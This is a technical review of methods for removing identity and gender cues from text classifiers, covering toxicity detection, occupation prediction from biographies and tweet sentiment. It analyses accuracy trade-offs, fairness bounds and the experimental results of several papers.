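Many sets of weights fit this example. Khani and Liang assume that training produces the one with the smallest sum of squares, because gradient descent, the usual training procedure, tends towards that solution in problems of this kind. Without the attribute, the first feature needs a weight of 2 and the second gets 0. With the attribute, *z*₁ and *s* can each get a weight of 1, which lowers the sum of squares from 4 to 2. The prediction is then *z*₁ + *s*, or 2*z*₁ + α*z*₂. The second feature therefore has an effective weight of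 α, even though it never varied in the training data.

Whether that is a good guess depends on α. On a new example with *z*₂ = 1, the squared error is 4 without the attribute and (2 − α)² with it. Using the attribute cuts the error to 1 if α is 1, but raises it to 9 if α is −1. Removing the attribute increases the error whenever α is between 0 and 4, because α is then closer than 0 to the true weight of 2.

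The general condition has the same structure. Let θ be the true weights of the target and β those of the attribute. Let Π be the projection onto the directions in which the training examples vary, and Σ = E[*zz*ᵀ] the matrix that describes how the features vary in the test data. The model gives the attribute the weight

*w* = βᵀΠθ / (1 + βᵀΠβ)

and, writing *U* for (*I* − Π)Σ(*I* − Π), the part of the test data's variation that training did not cover,

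error with the attribute − error without it = *w*²βᵀ*U*β − 2*w*βᵀ*U*θ.

Removal hurts when this difference is negative, which requires *w* and βᵀ*U*θ to have the same sign and |*w*| to be less than 2|βᵀ*U*θ| / βᵀ*U*β. That is, the attribute must relate to the target in the same direction in the unseen part of the test data as in the training data, and the model must not give the attribute too much weight.

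Because Σ describes the test data, the same removal can help one group and hurt another. Khani and Liang extend their example to three features with true weights [2, 2, 2] and an attribute with weights [1, 2, −2]. After the same single training example, the model with the attribute has effective weights of [2, 2, −2], and the model without it has [2, 0, 0]. For a group whose members differ mainly in the second feature, removal turns a perfect prediction into a poor one. For a group that differs mainly in the third, it halves the size of the errors. (One sentence in the paper has these two groups the wrong way round.)

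Removal does have one guaranteed benefit. For any example, some value of the attribute makes the full model, which uses the attribute, give the same prediction as the core model, which doesn't. So if an opponent can choose any value of the attribute that the theory allows, the full model's error is never lower than the core model's.

### Why balanced data do not guarantee a gain

A common way to reduce a classifier's reliance on identity terms is to balance the data, for example by adding harmless comments until each identity term is no more frequent in toxic comments than other words are. Removing the attribute from a model trained on balanced data can still hurt accuracy. Khani and Liang prove that no condition on the attribute and the target alone can rule this out. Unless the two are proportional, one can construct one test set on which removal helps and another on which it hurts, both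 with the same attribute values and targets as in training.

They illustrate half of this with an example that has four features, true weights [1, 0, 1, 0] and an attribute with weights [1, 1, −1, −1]. The attribute always equals 1, so it contains no information about the target. Set A in the table is theirs, and it is easy to add a set B that gives the opposite result.

| Example | Features | Attribute | Target | Prediction without attribute | Prediction with attribute |
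|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | [1, 0, 0, 0] | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Training | [0, 1, 0, 0] | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Test set A | [0, 2, 1, 0] | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1/3 |
| Test set A | [0, 2, 0, 1] | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1/3 |
| Test set B | [0, −2, 1, −4] | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Test set B | [−1, −1, 1, −4] | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The model without the attribute is closer to the target both times on set A, while the model with the attribute is exactly right both times on set B. The weight on the attribute depends on how the training examples resemble each other in all their other features, which a count of how often the attribute and target occur together doesn't capture.

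This result shows that balancing can fail, but not that it usually does. Removal never raises the error if the target and the attribute depend on entirely separate features and all features vary equally and independently in the test data. Words in real comments don't vary independently, though, so a developer can't rely on this guarantee.

When a model uses several attributes, removing one can increase its reliance on another. In another example, the model gives each of two attributes a weight of 2/3, and removing one raises the other's weight to 1. Khani and Liang observed a mild version of this in a classifier that detected lipstick in photographs of celebrities. Swapping the information about earrings lowered its accuracy by 15.4 points when it also had information about hair colour, and by 16.8 points when it did not. Something similar may have happened in NLPGuard's retrained classifiers,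 where about half of the important protected words had not been on the original list.

### What changes with more training data

The theory assumes fewer training examples than features. With more training data, fewer directions in feature space remain unseen, so the difference between the two models should shrink. The gap did narrow when Khani and Liang added labelled images in their paired-digit experiment.

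Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, study what happens when examples outnumber features and the labels contain noise. They measure reliance by giving the model an attribute from one example and the remaining features from another, then computing how far its output still follows the first example's label. Linear regression without a penalty on large weights shows no reliance on average. But developers usually add such a penalty to reduce overfitting, and it brings the reliance back. Much as in the two-feature example, the penalty favors spreading weight across correlated features because this keeps the weights small.

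Bombari and Mondelli prove that, with enough data and uncorrelated task features, the penalty with the lowest error on data from the same source lies in a range where reliance is above zero and still rising with the penalty. A developer who tunes a model on held-out data from the training source will therefore choose one with some reliance. That reliance is harmful on data where attribute and task features vary independently. If targets and outputs are scaled to mean 0 and mean square 1, and *C* measures reliance, the squared error on such data is at least 2 − 2√(1 − *C*²), which is 0.4 when *C* is 0.6.

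Dropping the penalty doesn't avoid the problem in large models. Bombari and Mondelli show that a simple kind of model with far more parameters than examples behaves like linear regression with a penalty, even when the model is trained without one. Their experiments use artificial data and images, so applying the result to text is an argument by analogy.

### Seventeen identity terms in Wikipedia comments

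For their toxicity experiment, Khani and Liang used 160,000 Wikipedia comments and a list of 50 identity terms compiled by earlier researchers. They kept the 17 terms that occur at least 30 times in both toxic and harmless comments. They then kept only the comments that contain one of those terms, about 11,000. They used 20% of these for training and 80% for testing, and gave the classifier labels for only 500 comments.

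The classifier is a logistic regression, which adds up one weight for each word. Its inputs are tf-idf scores, which rise with a word's frequency in a comment and fall with its frequency in the whole collection. With five hundred comments, most of the vocabulary is rare or unseen, so the experiment resembles the situation in the theory. In the core model's training and test comments, the same placeholder replaces every identity term. The figures are averages over 50 runs.

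| Classifier | Accuracy on ordinary test comments | Accuracy when the identity term is the worst possible one |
|---|---|---|
| Full model (sees identity terms) | 90.1% | 74.9% |
| Core model (terms masked) | 89.0% | 89.0% |
| Core model with self-training | 89.6% | 89.6% |

Ordinary accuracy varies by about 0.1 points between runs, so the 1.1-point loss is not due to chance. With the worst possible identity terms, the core model is 14.1 points ahead. No natural collection of comments has the worst term in every comment, so 74.9% is a lower bound on accuracy for comments that differ only in their identity terms, not a forecast for any particular new source.

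Average accuracy doesn't show most of the removal's effect, which was to make accuracy much more even across identity terms, especially for harmless comments. Khani and Liang split the comments into 34 groups, one toxic and one harmless for each term. Among the toxic groups, the largest difference in accuracy between two terms fell from 70.1 points to 28.4 in the core model. Among the harmless groups, it fell from 20.5 points to 1.8.

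Accuracy changed most on comments containing "gay", rising by 19 points on the harmless ones and falling by 40 on the toxic ones. The full model had evidently used the word as a sign of toxicity, which caught a lot of abuse but also raised many false alarms. Which model is more accurate on these comments depends on how many of them are toxic. If the toxic share is *t*, masking the term changes accuracy by 19(1 − *t*) − 40*t* points, which is zero when *t* is about 32%. Masking would therefore raise accuracy on these comments on a forum where the toxic share is lower than that and reduce it where the share is higher, provided that the toxic and harmless comments are otherwise similar to the ones tested.

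The change in a term's recognition rate had no clear relation to the share of comments containing that term that were toxic. Rates changed little for "straight" and "young" and a lot for "male" and "Chinese". This fits the theory, in which the link between attribute and label is only part of what matters.

However, the experiment doesn't show that the whole loss comes from the way a model fills gaps. Among the errors, Khani and Liang found comments that can be toxic with one identity term and not with another. They also found biased labels, such as a toxic label on a comment that only said a user was gay. In both cases the label depends on the identity term, so the remaining words aren't enough to predict it. With biased labels, a drop in measured accuracy may even be an improvement, since the core model is marked wrong when it doesn't reproduce the annotators' prejudice.

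### Recovering accuracy with unlabelled comments

Khani and Liang propose self-training as a remedy. A developer first trains the full model on the labelled data and uses it to label a larger set of unlabelled texts, then trains a new model on both sets with the attribute removed. The new model learns from the full model's labels how to weigh features that the original labelled data did not cover.

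In the two-feature example, unlabelled data would include variation in *z*₂, so the new model would learn the weights [2, α] with no weight on the attribute. Khani and Liang prove that in their linear setting, with more independent unlabelled examples than features, the new model makes the same predictions as the full model. This includes the full model's bad guesses, so if α is −1, self-training restores the larger error.

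For toxicity, it raised accuracy from 89.0% to 89.6%, recovering a little over half of the loss. Khani and Liang attribute the remaining loss to the annotation problems, which unlabelled comments can't fix. Another possible reason is that the proof holds only if the other features determine the attribute, and the rest of a comment often doesn't reveal which group it mentions.

On the paired digits, self-training brought overall accuracy back to the full model's level. But on pairs that don't match, the self-trained model was 56.7% accurate, compared with 53.4% for the full model and 64.1% for the core model. If half the pairs matched, it would be about 76% accurate, three points below the core model. So self-training improved accuracy on data like the training data but lost most of the core model's gain on data where the correlation is weaker. Khani and Liang's results table gives only the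 overall score for the toxicity classifier, so we can't tell whether self-training also lowered accuracy on comments about particular groups.

### Why NLPGuard's F1 rose on comments from the same source

Greco and colleagues found that macro-F1 rose from 0.815 to 0.828 when they deleted protected words. Several differences in design could explain why they found no such loss, and nobody has varied them one at a time.

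The choice of test comments may be enough to explain why Khani and Liang's result differs from NLPGuard's. Khani and Liang tested only on comments that contain an identity term, which make up about 7% of the collection. On a test set of all kinds of comments, like NLPGuard's, a 1.1-point fall on that 7% would lower overall accuracy by less than 0.1 points, too little to notice.

NLPGuard also used about 160,000 labelled comments instead of 500, and it started from a BERT already trained on general text. Both differences should make the model rely less on defaults for what the training data leaves undetermined. If so, the effect that Khani and Liang isolated would be much weaker in a fine-tuned BERT than in a word-counting model trained on 500 examples.

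The removal was less complete in NLPGuard because it left protected words in the test comments, whereas Khani and Liang masked them there too. A classifier that still partly relies on these words will also keep some of the accuracy that came from relying on them.

Finally, the studies used different measures. Greco and colleagues observed fewer false alarms after removal, and Khani and Liang's classifier also raised fewer on harmless comments containing "gay". Its accuracy on the 11,000 comments fell because the additional abuse it missed outweighed this improvement. F1 for a fairly rare class can rise when false alarms fall, even if the classifier misses slightly more of that class. NLPGuard's AUC did fall slightly, so the two sets of results are compatible.

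### The base-rate bound

Some methods go further than hiding words and try to make a classifier's predictions statistically independent of group, a condition fairness researchers call demographic parity. A toxicity classifier would then flag the same share of comments about every group. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that demographic parity forces errors whenever groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of texts that truly belong to the positive class (here, toxic comments).

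The proof is short. Suppose the classifier flags a share *q* of the comments about each of two groups, whose base rates are π₀ and π₁. If 90% of the comments about a group are toxic and the classifier flags only 50%, it must be wrong about at least 40%. In general, the error rate *e* in each group is at least the distance between the share flagged and the base rate:

*e*₀ ≥ |*q* − π₀| and *e*₁ ≥ |*q* − π₁|

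The distances from *q* to the two base rates can't add up to less than the distance between the base rates, so

*e*₀ + *e*₁ ≥ |π₀ − π₁|.

If a classifier must flag the same share of two groups with base rates of 0.9 and 0.1, its error rates on the two groups must sum to at least 0.8. If the groups are the same size, it is at most 60% accurate, however good its features are. Flagging half of each group could produce a 40% error rate in both. Flagging 90% of each could produce no errors in the first group and an 80% error rate in the second. The overall error rate can obscure this difference if the second group is small. At 5% of the comments, that group's errors would add only 4 percentage points.

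On a test set where half of the comments about each group are toxic, |π₀ − π₁| is zero, so the bound no longer rules out perfect accuracy under equal flagging. A perfect classifier would flag half of each group. But a classifier made to flag equally on the skewed data may still do poorly on the balanced set. Suppose it flags half of each group on the skewed data with as few errors as possible. In the group with a base rate of 0.9, it catches 5/9 of the toxic comments and raises no false alarms. In the other, it catches all the toxic comments and flags 4/9 of the harmless ones. If it keeps those rates on the balanced set, it still misclassifies about 22% of the comments in each group, and it no longer flags the groups equally, flagging 28% of the first and 72% of the second.

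The bound applies to methods designed to make predictions independent of group, as many adversarial and representation-based methods are. Masking identity terms stops a classifier from using them, but it doesn't make the share of flagged comments equal across groups. If comments about one group contain more insults, a classifier that relies only on insults will still flag a larger share of those comments. The bound therefore doesn't explain the loss of accuracy in Khani and Liang's experiment.

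The minimum error is lower when predictions are only approximately independent of group membership. Zhao and Gordon show that the two groups' error rates must sum to at least the difference in their base rates minus the difference in the shares of each group flagged. They tested this on US census records by training a network to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year. The base rates were 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women. During training, they penalised the network whenever a second network correctly guessed gender from its internal representation.

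| Strength of the penalty | Overall error | Sum of the two groups' errors | Difference in share predicted to earn $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0.275 | 0.189 |
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 0.278 | 0.190 |
| 1 | 16.2% | 0.286 | 0.113 |
| 5 | 16.6% | 0.295 | 0.032 |
| 50 | 20.1% | 0.360 | 0.028 |

Error rises with every increase in the penalty's strength, as Zhao and Gordon expected, but by very unequal amounts. Raising the strength to 5 shrank the difference between men and women by more than four fifths and added less than one point of error. The last increase added 3.5 points and reduced the difference by almost nothing. At that setting, the bound requires the two groups' errors to sum to only about 0.17, less than half of the 0.360 observed. Most of the error is therefore not mathematically necessary, and the jump suggests that the strongest penalty damaged features the task needed.

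### Independence within each label

Two papers from 2026 refine the bound by distinguishing between independence overall and independence within each label. In a toxicity classifier, independence within each label would mean that the model treats toxic comments about different groups alike, and does the same for harmless comments. The classifier then has the same detection and false-alarm rates for each group, but may still flag more comments about a group that attracts more abuse. Zhao and Gordon's bound does not apply to such a classifier.

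In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) compared making a model's representation independent of group overall with making it independent within each label. They used five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks, and widened the differences in base rates between groups by deleting half of the positive examples from the group that had fewer. On the tabular data, overall independence lowered AUC by 0.07 to 0.19, while independence within each label lowered it by at most 0.03. On the X-rays, both lowered AUC by about 0.01, though a separate classifier could still partly recover the patient's group from the representation. None of the data is text, and no method removed the group information completely.

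They also prove a result about correlation shift. Suppose the base rates change, but the distribution of texts within each combination of group and label stays the same. Independence within each label then still holds, but overall independence generally does not. As the base rates moved apart in their experiment, the difference in positive predictions under overall independence grew from 0.02 to 0.19, while the difference in error rates under independence within each label fell from 0.05 to 0.03. If a classifier has the same detection and false-alarm rates for every group, its accuracy under such a shift depends only on the overall share of toxic comments, not on which groups those comments are about.

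A developer might want both kinds of independence at once. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove that when base rates differ, features with both properties contain no information about the label at all. They also show how much has to give. For a yes-or-no classifier, let ε be the difference between the groups in the share flagged, and ρ the larger of the differences in detection rate and false-alarm rate. Within each group,

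|detection rate − false-alarm rate| ≤ (ε + ρ) / |π₀ − π₁|.

Suppose the base rates are 0.9 and 0.1, and a classifier catches 90% of toxic comments and flags 10% of harmless ones in both groups. Its ρ is zero, so the rates at which it flags the two groups must differ by at least 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. They differ by exactly that much, because it flags 82% of comments in one group and 18% in the other. When Matsui Smola and Smola tested established methods for learning fair features on income and criminal-justice data, most fell well short of this limit, giving up more predictive information than their level of fairness required.

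## Removing gender cues from occupation classifiers trained on biographies

The simplest way to stop an occupation classifier from using gender is to delete the words that state it. De-Arteaga and colleagues "scrubbed" the biographies by removing each person's first name and the words "he", "she", "her", "his", "him", "hers", "himself", "herself", "mr", "mrs" and "ms". They scrubbed both the training and test texts, whereas Greco and colleagues edited only the training data.

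They compared three types of classifier with and without scrubbing. A bag-of-words classifier uses only which words occur in a text. An embedding classifier averages the words' embeddings, which are vectors like GloVe's. A recurrent neural network processes the words in sequence, forwards and backwards, and learns how much weight to give each one. The paper reports that accuracy stayed "roughly the same" and that the true-positive-rate gaps shrank, but shows both results only in charts.

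Other papers give figures for the same comparison. *What's in a Name?* (Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2019) used a bag of words, Prost and colleagues used a recurrent network, and *Don't Just Clean It, Proxy Clean It* (Panda, Kobren and colleagues, 2022) used a fine-tuned BERT.

| Classifier | Performance before | Performance after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words (Romanov and colleagues) | 78.8% | 78.5% | 17.3 points | 11.1 points |
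| Recurrent network (Prost and colleagues) | 81.8% | 80.4% | 9.1 points | 7.0 points |
| BERT (Panda and colleagues) | 86.0% | 85.9% | 14.5 points | 10.3 points |

The rows are not comparable with each other. Performance is accuracy in the last two, but in the first it is the average share of people recognised per occupation. The gap is a plain average for the recurrent network and a root mean square for the others. Within each row, scrubbing closed between 23% and 36% of the gap, at a cost of 0.1 to 1.4 points. (Panda and colleagues write that they used already scrubbed biographies throughout. Masking the pronouns would then have changed nothing, so their "before" classifier presumably did see them.)

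The recurrent network lost the most accuracy, perhaps because Prost and colleagues deleted a longer list of words, which left broken sentences for a model that reads words in order. They also tried keeping the words and removing the gender component from every embedding, so that "he" and "she" became identical. Accuracy was then 81.7% and the gap was 6.9 points, which suggests that most of the 1.4-point loss came from damage to the sentences.

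A less thorough version of the same technique, which removed the gender component only from neutral words and left it in words such as "she", widened the gap from 9.1 to 11.9 points. About 95% of the words in a biography are neutral, and the slight, erratic gender associations of their embeddings had partly obscured the signal from the pronouns. Removing those associations made the pronouns easier for the classifier to use.

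### Words that go on signalling gender

De-Arteaga and colleagues tested how much gender information remained in scrubbed biographies by training separate classifiers to predict gender from them, using equal numbers of men and women in each of 21 occupations. The bag-of-words classifier was right 65.5% of the time and the recurrent network 68.2%, compared with 50% by chance. The network gave the most attention to the words "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female".

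The occupation classifier appears to use such words as substitutes. When the researchers trained it without pronouns, its attention to the word "women" increased in every occupation. Its advantage for women in an occupation also still correlated with the share of women in that occupation, but the correlation fell from 0.85 to 0.74 for the bag of words, from 0.86 to 0.71 for the averaged embeddings and from 0.82 to 0.74 for the network.

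Scrubbing only the training data carries a further risk. When De-Arteaga and colleagues ran the network trained on scrubbed biographies on unscrubbed ones, it assigned more attention to "she" than a network trained with pronouns did. "She" had not appeared in its training biographies, but the word's embedding resembles those of other words the network had learned to use.

### A penalty based on names

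Many debiasing methods require the gender of everyone in the training data, which a company may not have recorded or may be legally barred from using. Romanov and colleagues use names instead, because embeddings of names reflect gender and race. When they grouped the names in the biographies into twelve clusters by embedding, some clusters consisted mostly of women's names and one mostly of Asian names.

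Their method adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × penalty

The constant λ sets the penalty's strength. Let *p* be the probability that the classifier gives to a person's true occupation, and *n* the average of the embeddings of the person's first and last names. Romanov and colleagues calculate the penalty for each occupation and then average over occupations. They propose two versions. The cluster penalty compares the mean probability *p̄* between each pair of the *k* name clusters:

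1 / (*k*(*k* − 1)) × Σᵤ,ᵥ (*p̄*ᵤ − *p̄*ᵥ)²

If there were two clusters, and the classifier gave surgeons in one an average probability of 0.7 and surgeons in the other 0.5, the penalty for surgeons would be 0.04. The covariance penalty needs no clusters. It measures how far *p* rises and falls with the numbers in the name's embedding:

‖E[(*p* − μₚ)(*n* − μₙ)]‖

Here μₚ and μₙ are the averages for that occupation, and the bars denote the length of the resulting vector. Only the penalty uses names, so the finished classifier doesn't need them. Both versions compare people only within one occupation, so Zhao and Gordon's bound does not apply.

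| Biographies | Penalty (λ = 2) | Average share recognised | Gender gap | Race gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unscrubbed | None | 78.8% | 17.3 | 5.1 |
| Unscrubbed | Cluster | 78.1% | 16.5 | 4.7 |
| Unscrubbed | Covariance | 77.9% | 16.9 | 4.8 |
| Scrubbed | None | 78.5% | 11.1 | 4.9 |
| Scrubbed | Cluster | 77.8% | 11.2 | 4.6 |
| Scrubbed | Covariance | 77.5% | 10.8 | 4.6 |

The abstract's claim of "almost no reduction" in the true positive rate is accurate, since the largest loss is one point. But the method also barely reduced bias on the biographies. Its best result on unscrubbed text narrowed the 17.3-point gender gap by only 0.8 points, while scrubbing alone narrowed it by 6.2 points with a smaller loss in the true positive rate.

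The penalty worked much better on census records, where the task is to predict high earners. The covariance version cut the gender gap from 29.9 to 16.3 points and lowered the recognition rate by half a point. A stronger penalty cut the gap to 4.6 points and lowered the recognition rate by 7.3%. When the penalty eliminated the gap, the recognition rate fell to 50%, which is chance for two classes.

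Romanov and colleagues suspect that overfitting limited the method on biographies. With a vocabulary of over 11,000 words, the classifier can satisfy the penalty by fitting quirks of the training texts. Under the cluster penalty, the gender gap on the scrubbed biographies was 5 points in training and 11.2 in testing. So a reduction in bias can largely disappear on new texts, even ones from the same source.

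### Levelling down

Levelling down means closing a gap between two groups only by making people worse off. Zhu, Stureborg and Fain (2023) propose a test for it, called xGAP-Debias, in *Do Not Harm Protected Groups in Debiasing Language Representation Models*. A debiasing technique passes for an occupation if the gap shrinks and the group that did worse before debiasing does no worse afterwards.

They applied the test to four techniques. Equality of opportunity adjusts a classifier towards recognising men and women in the same occupation at equal rates. Decoupling trains one classifier for men and another for women. Counterfactual augmentation adds copies of the training texts with the gendered words swapped. The fourth is INLP. The figures are averages over five runs.

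| Technique | Accuracy | Gap (root mean square) | Women recognised | Men recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9% | 15.7 | 80.6% | 78.7% |
| Equality of opportunity | 72.8% | 12.0 | 73.4% | 71.4% |
| Decoupling | 79.9% | 15.6 | 80.6% | 78.7% |
| Counterfactual augmentation | 79.8% | 14.2 | 80.6% | 78.5% |
| INLP | 78.1% | 12.1 | 78.9% | 76.8% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the techniques either fail to reduce the gap or reduce it by harming performance, including for the group they should help. None passed the test in more than half of the occupations. The results by occupation for equality of opportunity show what levelling down looks like:

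| Occupation | Men recognised | Women recognised | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | 62.4% → 40.2% | 36.1% → 36.9% | 26.2 → 3.3 |
| Nurse | 70.4% → 69.9% | 80.5% → 69.9% | 10.1 → 0.2 |
| Teacher | 45.4% → 34.5% | 59.0% → 36.7% | 13.6 → 2.1 |
| Psychologist | 62.3% → 73.7% | 65.3% → 48.4% | 3.0 → 25.3 |

The gap between men and women shrank by 23 points for surgeons, but less than one point of that came from better results for women. A hospital that used the classifier to advertise a post to surgeons would reach hardly any more women and about a third fewer men. For teachers, the results got much worse for both groups. For psychologists, the technique overcorrected and opened a large gap in the other direction. In all 28 occupations, the classifier did worse on the group it had served better, and in 18 of them it did worse on the other group too.

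The verdict is too harsh on counterfactual augmentation, which closed a tenth of the gap while lowering accuracy by only 0.1 points. It raised recognition of both male and female nurses. Its most striking success was raising recognition of female rappers from 68% to 83% while barely changing recognition of male rappers, although the dataset has so few female rappers that this amounts to a handful of people. INLP raised recognition of female surgeons from 36% to 43%, but that figure has a standard deviation of about nine points across runs. INLP also used BERT's representations while the other classifiers did not, so its overall loss combines the effects of INLP and of switching to BERT.

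Zhu and colleagues deleted common words, including "he", "she", "his" and "her", before training. Their original classifier therefore relied less on gender than one might assume, which may be why swapping gendered words changed so little.

### Masking the substitutes as well

If words such as "husband" still signal gender after scrubbing, a developer can hide them too. Panda and colleagues developed a method, D-BIAS, that replaces both pronouns and their most closely associated words with a mask symbol. It scores each word *w* by its normalised pointwise mutual information with a group of pronouns *a*:

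log[*p*(*w*, *a*) / (*p*(*w*)*p*(*a*))] / −log *p*(*w*, *a*)

The score is 0 if the word and the pronouns occur together as often as they would by chance, and 1 if neither ever occurs without the other. If women's pronouns occur in 46% of all biographies and a word occurs in 2% of all biographies, always alongside those pronouns, the word scores only about 0.2, because the pronouns usually occur without it. D-BIAS masks every word that scores above a threshold, which the researchers chose based on accuracy on held-out biographies.

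| What the method masks | Accuracy | Gap (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.0% | 14.5 |
| Pronouns only | 85.9% | 10.3 |
| Pronouns and associated words (D-BIAS) | 84.4% | 8.8 |
| 30% of all words, at random | 85.4% | 11.0 |

Compared with masking only pronouns, D-BIAS narrowed the gap by another 1.5 points and lowered accuracy by another 1.5 points. Some loss of accuracy is expected, because words associated with gender can also be evidence of occupation. For example, "software" and "computers" occur more often in men's biographies and "yoga" in women's. D-BIAS narrowed the gap most for occupations where it was very large, cutting it from about 36 points to 12 for the occupation "model". Panda and colleagues don't give separate recognition rates for men and women, so some of the narrowing may come from lower recognition of whichever gender was recognised more often.

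Random masking achieved most of the reduction that pronoun masking did. If the randomly masked texts had already had their pronouns removed, as the paper's description implies, that removal explains the result. Either way, hiding the associated words contributed less than the full fall from 14.5 to 8.8.

### Removing shortcuts without naming them

In *MABR*, Yin, Wang and Ling (2025) try to reduce bias without specifying gender or any other attribute. They attach a small detector to each layer of the model. The detector predicts whether the model will classify a text correctly, using only that layer's representation and not the correct occupation. If the prediction is confident, they infer that the text contains a simple cue the model uses as a shortcut. They mark such texts as biased, along with any that the model misclassifies.

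Additional small networks then learn to distinguish marked texts from unmarked ones, while training adjusts the main model to make this difficult. The assumption that easy texts are biased is questionable. A biography that mentions nursing school is easy to classify because nursing school is good evidence that the person is a nurse.

On the biographies, MABR cut the root-mean-square gap of a BERT classifier from 13.5 to 10.1 points, while accuracy fell from 86.9% to 85.7%. With RoBERTa, the gap fell from 13.2 to 10.9 points and accuracy from 86.3% to 85.2%. With both models, MABR produced the smallest gap of the methods compared, which included INLP.

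The loss of accuracy is small partly because Yin and colleagues kept the latest version of the model whose accuracy was at least 98% of the best achieved, which limits the loss to about 1.7 points. The experiment therefore shows how much bias MABR removes within that limit. They don't compare it with scrubbing, which in Panda and colleagues' experiment brought BERT's gap down to 10.3 points while losing a tenth as much accuracy. The two papers trained their models differently, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that MABR is mainly useful when nobody knows which words to delete.

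### Prompting language models instead of training classifiers

More recent papers use a general-purpose language model to name the occupation. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) did this with Llama 3.1 on a reduced version of the dataset. Self-Debiasing lowered the root-mean-square gap from 28.5 to 25.9 points without levelling down, since accuracy rose for both men and women, and from 72.4% to 76.5% overall. The remaining gap is still more than twice MABR's, and the model was less accurate than a fine-tuned BERT. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, so these figures don't indicate what the best current models would score.

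*Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) tested 16 small language models on 30,000 of the biographies. It measured the gender gap as total variation distance, the share of occupation predictions for one gender that would have to change to match the distribution for the other. The gap was 13.3% for SmolLM2-1.7B and 28.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B. But SmolLM2-1.7B's accuracy was 28.7%, slightly below the 30% it would have scored by always answering "professor".

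A classifier that always answered "professor" would also have a gap of zero. A perfect classifier would have a gap of about 23%, based on Prost and colleagues' counts, because men and women in the dataset have different occupations. A low gap on this measure therefore doesn't indicate a good classifier unless accuracy is also high.

### When gender no longer predicts the label

The classifiers trained on these biographies were all tested on texts from the same crawl, with the same link between gender and occupation. In those tests, removing explicit gender cues can lower accuracy by as little as 0.1 to 0.3 points on average. This is weak evidence of how much accuracy would be lost on CVs, or in a country where most surgeons are women.

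Panda and colleagues varied the link between identity terms and toxicity in a separate experiment on toxic comments. On Wikipedia comments from the same source as the training data, D-BIAS lowered accuracy from 98.4% to 98.1%. On artificial sentences made by inserting each of 50 identity terms into toxic and harmless templates, it raised accuracy from 95.9% to 96.6% and cut the average false-alarm rate from 7.3% to 1.8%. They ran no equivalent test on occupations.

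The closest test comes from recruitment. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, used 24,000 synthetic CVs that include short biographies. Each CV has a fair suitability score and a gender-biased one. They trained models on the biased scores, as a company with a history of discrimination would, then counted how many of the 100 candidates with the highest fair scores appeared in each model's top 100.

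Averaged over nine text-embedding models, scrubbing the biographies raised the share of the best women found from 40% to 66% and lowered the share of the best men found from 93% to 82%. The average of the two rose from 67% to 74%. Average error against the biased scores grew slightly, from 0.057 to 0.060 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a company that checked its model only against its own past decisions would have seen a small loss of accuracy. Gender could still be predicted from the scrubbed CVs 75% to 80% of the time, so the improvement did not depend on removing every trace of it. The training and test CVs came from the same synthetic collection, so the experiment changes how gender relates to the scores but not the kind of text.

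## Hiding the author's race or gender in sentiment classification of tweets

A tweet rarely states its author's race, but spelling and word choice can reveal it. No short list of words covers all these clues, so a developer can't delete them the way they can delete the words that reveal gender in a biography. Most methods for this task therefore leave the text unchanged and alter what the classifier learns from it. They usually aim to train a classifier that can tell happy tweets from sad ones but whose internal representation hides the author's race or gender.

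### Emoji as labels, dialect as a proxy

Elazar and Goldberg, in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, built the dataset that later papers reuse. They started from 59.2 million tweets by 2.8 million users. Earlier researchers had estimated each author's group from the author's location and the words of the tweet. Elazar and Goldberg kept tweets assigned to African American English or Standard American English with more than 80% confidence, and used dialect as a stand-in for whether the author is black or white. They labelled each tweet's sentiment by its positive or negative emoji, then deleted the emoji from the text.

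An answer counts as correct if it matches the deleted emoji, but the remaining words often don't determine which emoji that was. Elazar and Goldberg read through the classifier's errors and found many ambiguous tweets, such as one whose writer is both angry and happy with someone. A score of 67% is therefore less poor than it looks. The words of the tweets also helped to produce the "race" labels, so strictly speaking the methods below hide a dialect. Because the labels came partly from the words, the text predicts "race" unusually well, and a classifier trained to do so was right 83.9% of the time.

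The dataset has no gender labels. For gender and age, Elazar and Goldberg used tweets by 436 other users, and the task was to predict whether a tweet had mentioned another user. The evidence on hiding gender in tweets therefore comes from this task, not sentiment classification.

### Training against an adversary

Adversarial training adds a second classifier that tries to guess the author's group. The model has an encoder, which reads the tweet word by word and turns it into a list of numbers. The sentiment classifier and the adversary both receive that list. Each training step works as follows:

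1. The encoder converts a tweet into its representation.
2. The sentiment classifier predicts the sentiment from it, and the adversary predicts the group.
3. Training adjusts each of the two classifiers to reduce its own error.
4. Training adjusts the encoder to reduce the sentiment error and increase the adversary's error.

The encoder and the sentiment classifier thus minimise

sentiment loss − λ × adversary's loss,

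while the adversary minimises its own loss. Gradient reversal makes it possible to do all this in one pass. A gradient tells training how to change each number in the model to reduce an error. A special layer between the encoder and the adversary passes the representation on unchanged, but multiplies the gradients that come back by −λ. The adversary learns normally, while the encoder receives the opposite of the instructions that would help it.

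Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new attacker on its output. They ran the experiment on balanced data and on skewed data, which had equal numbers of happy and sad tweets overall but in which one group wrote most of the happy ones. In the skewed case, they still trained and tested the attacker on balanced data so that it could not guess the group from the sentiment.

| Task and hidden attribute | Data | Accuracy before → after | Leakage before → after |
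|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | Balanced | 67.4% → 64.7% | 64.5% → 56.0% |
| Sentiment, race | Skewed | 79.5% → 76.8% | 73.5% → 60.6% |
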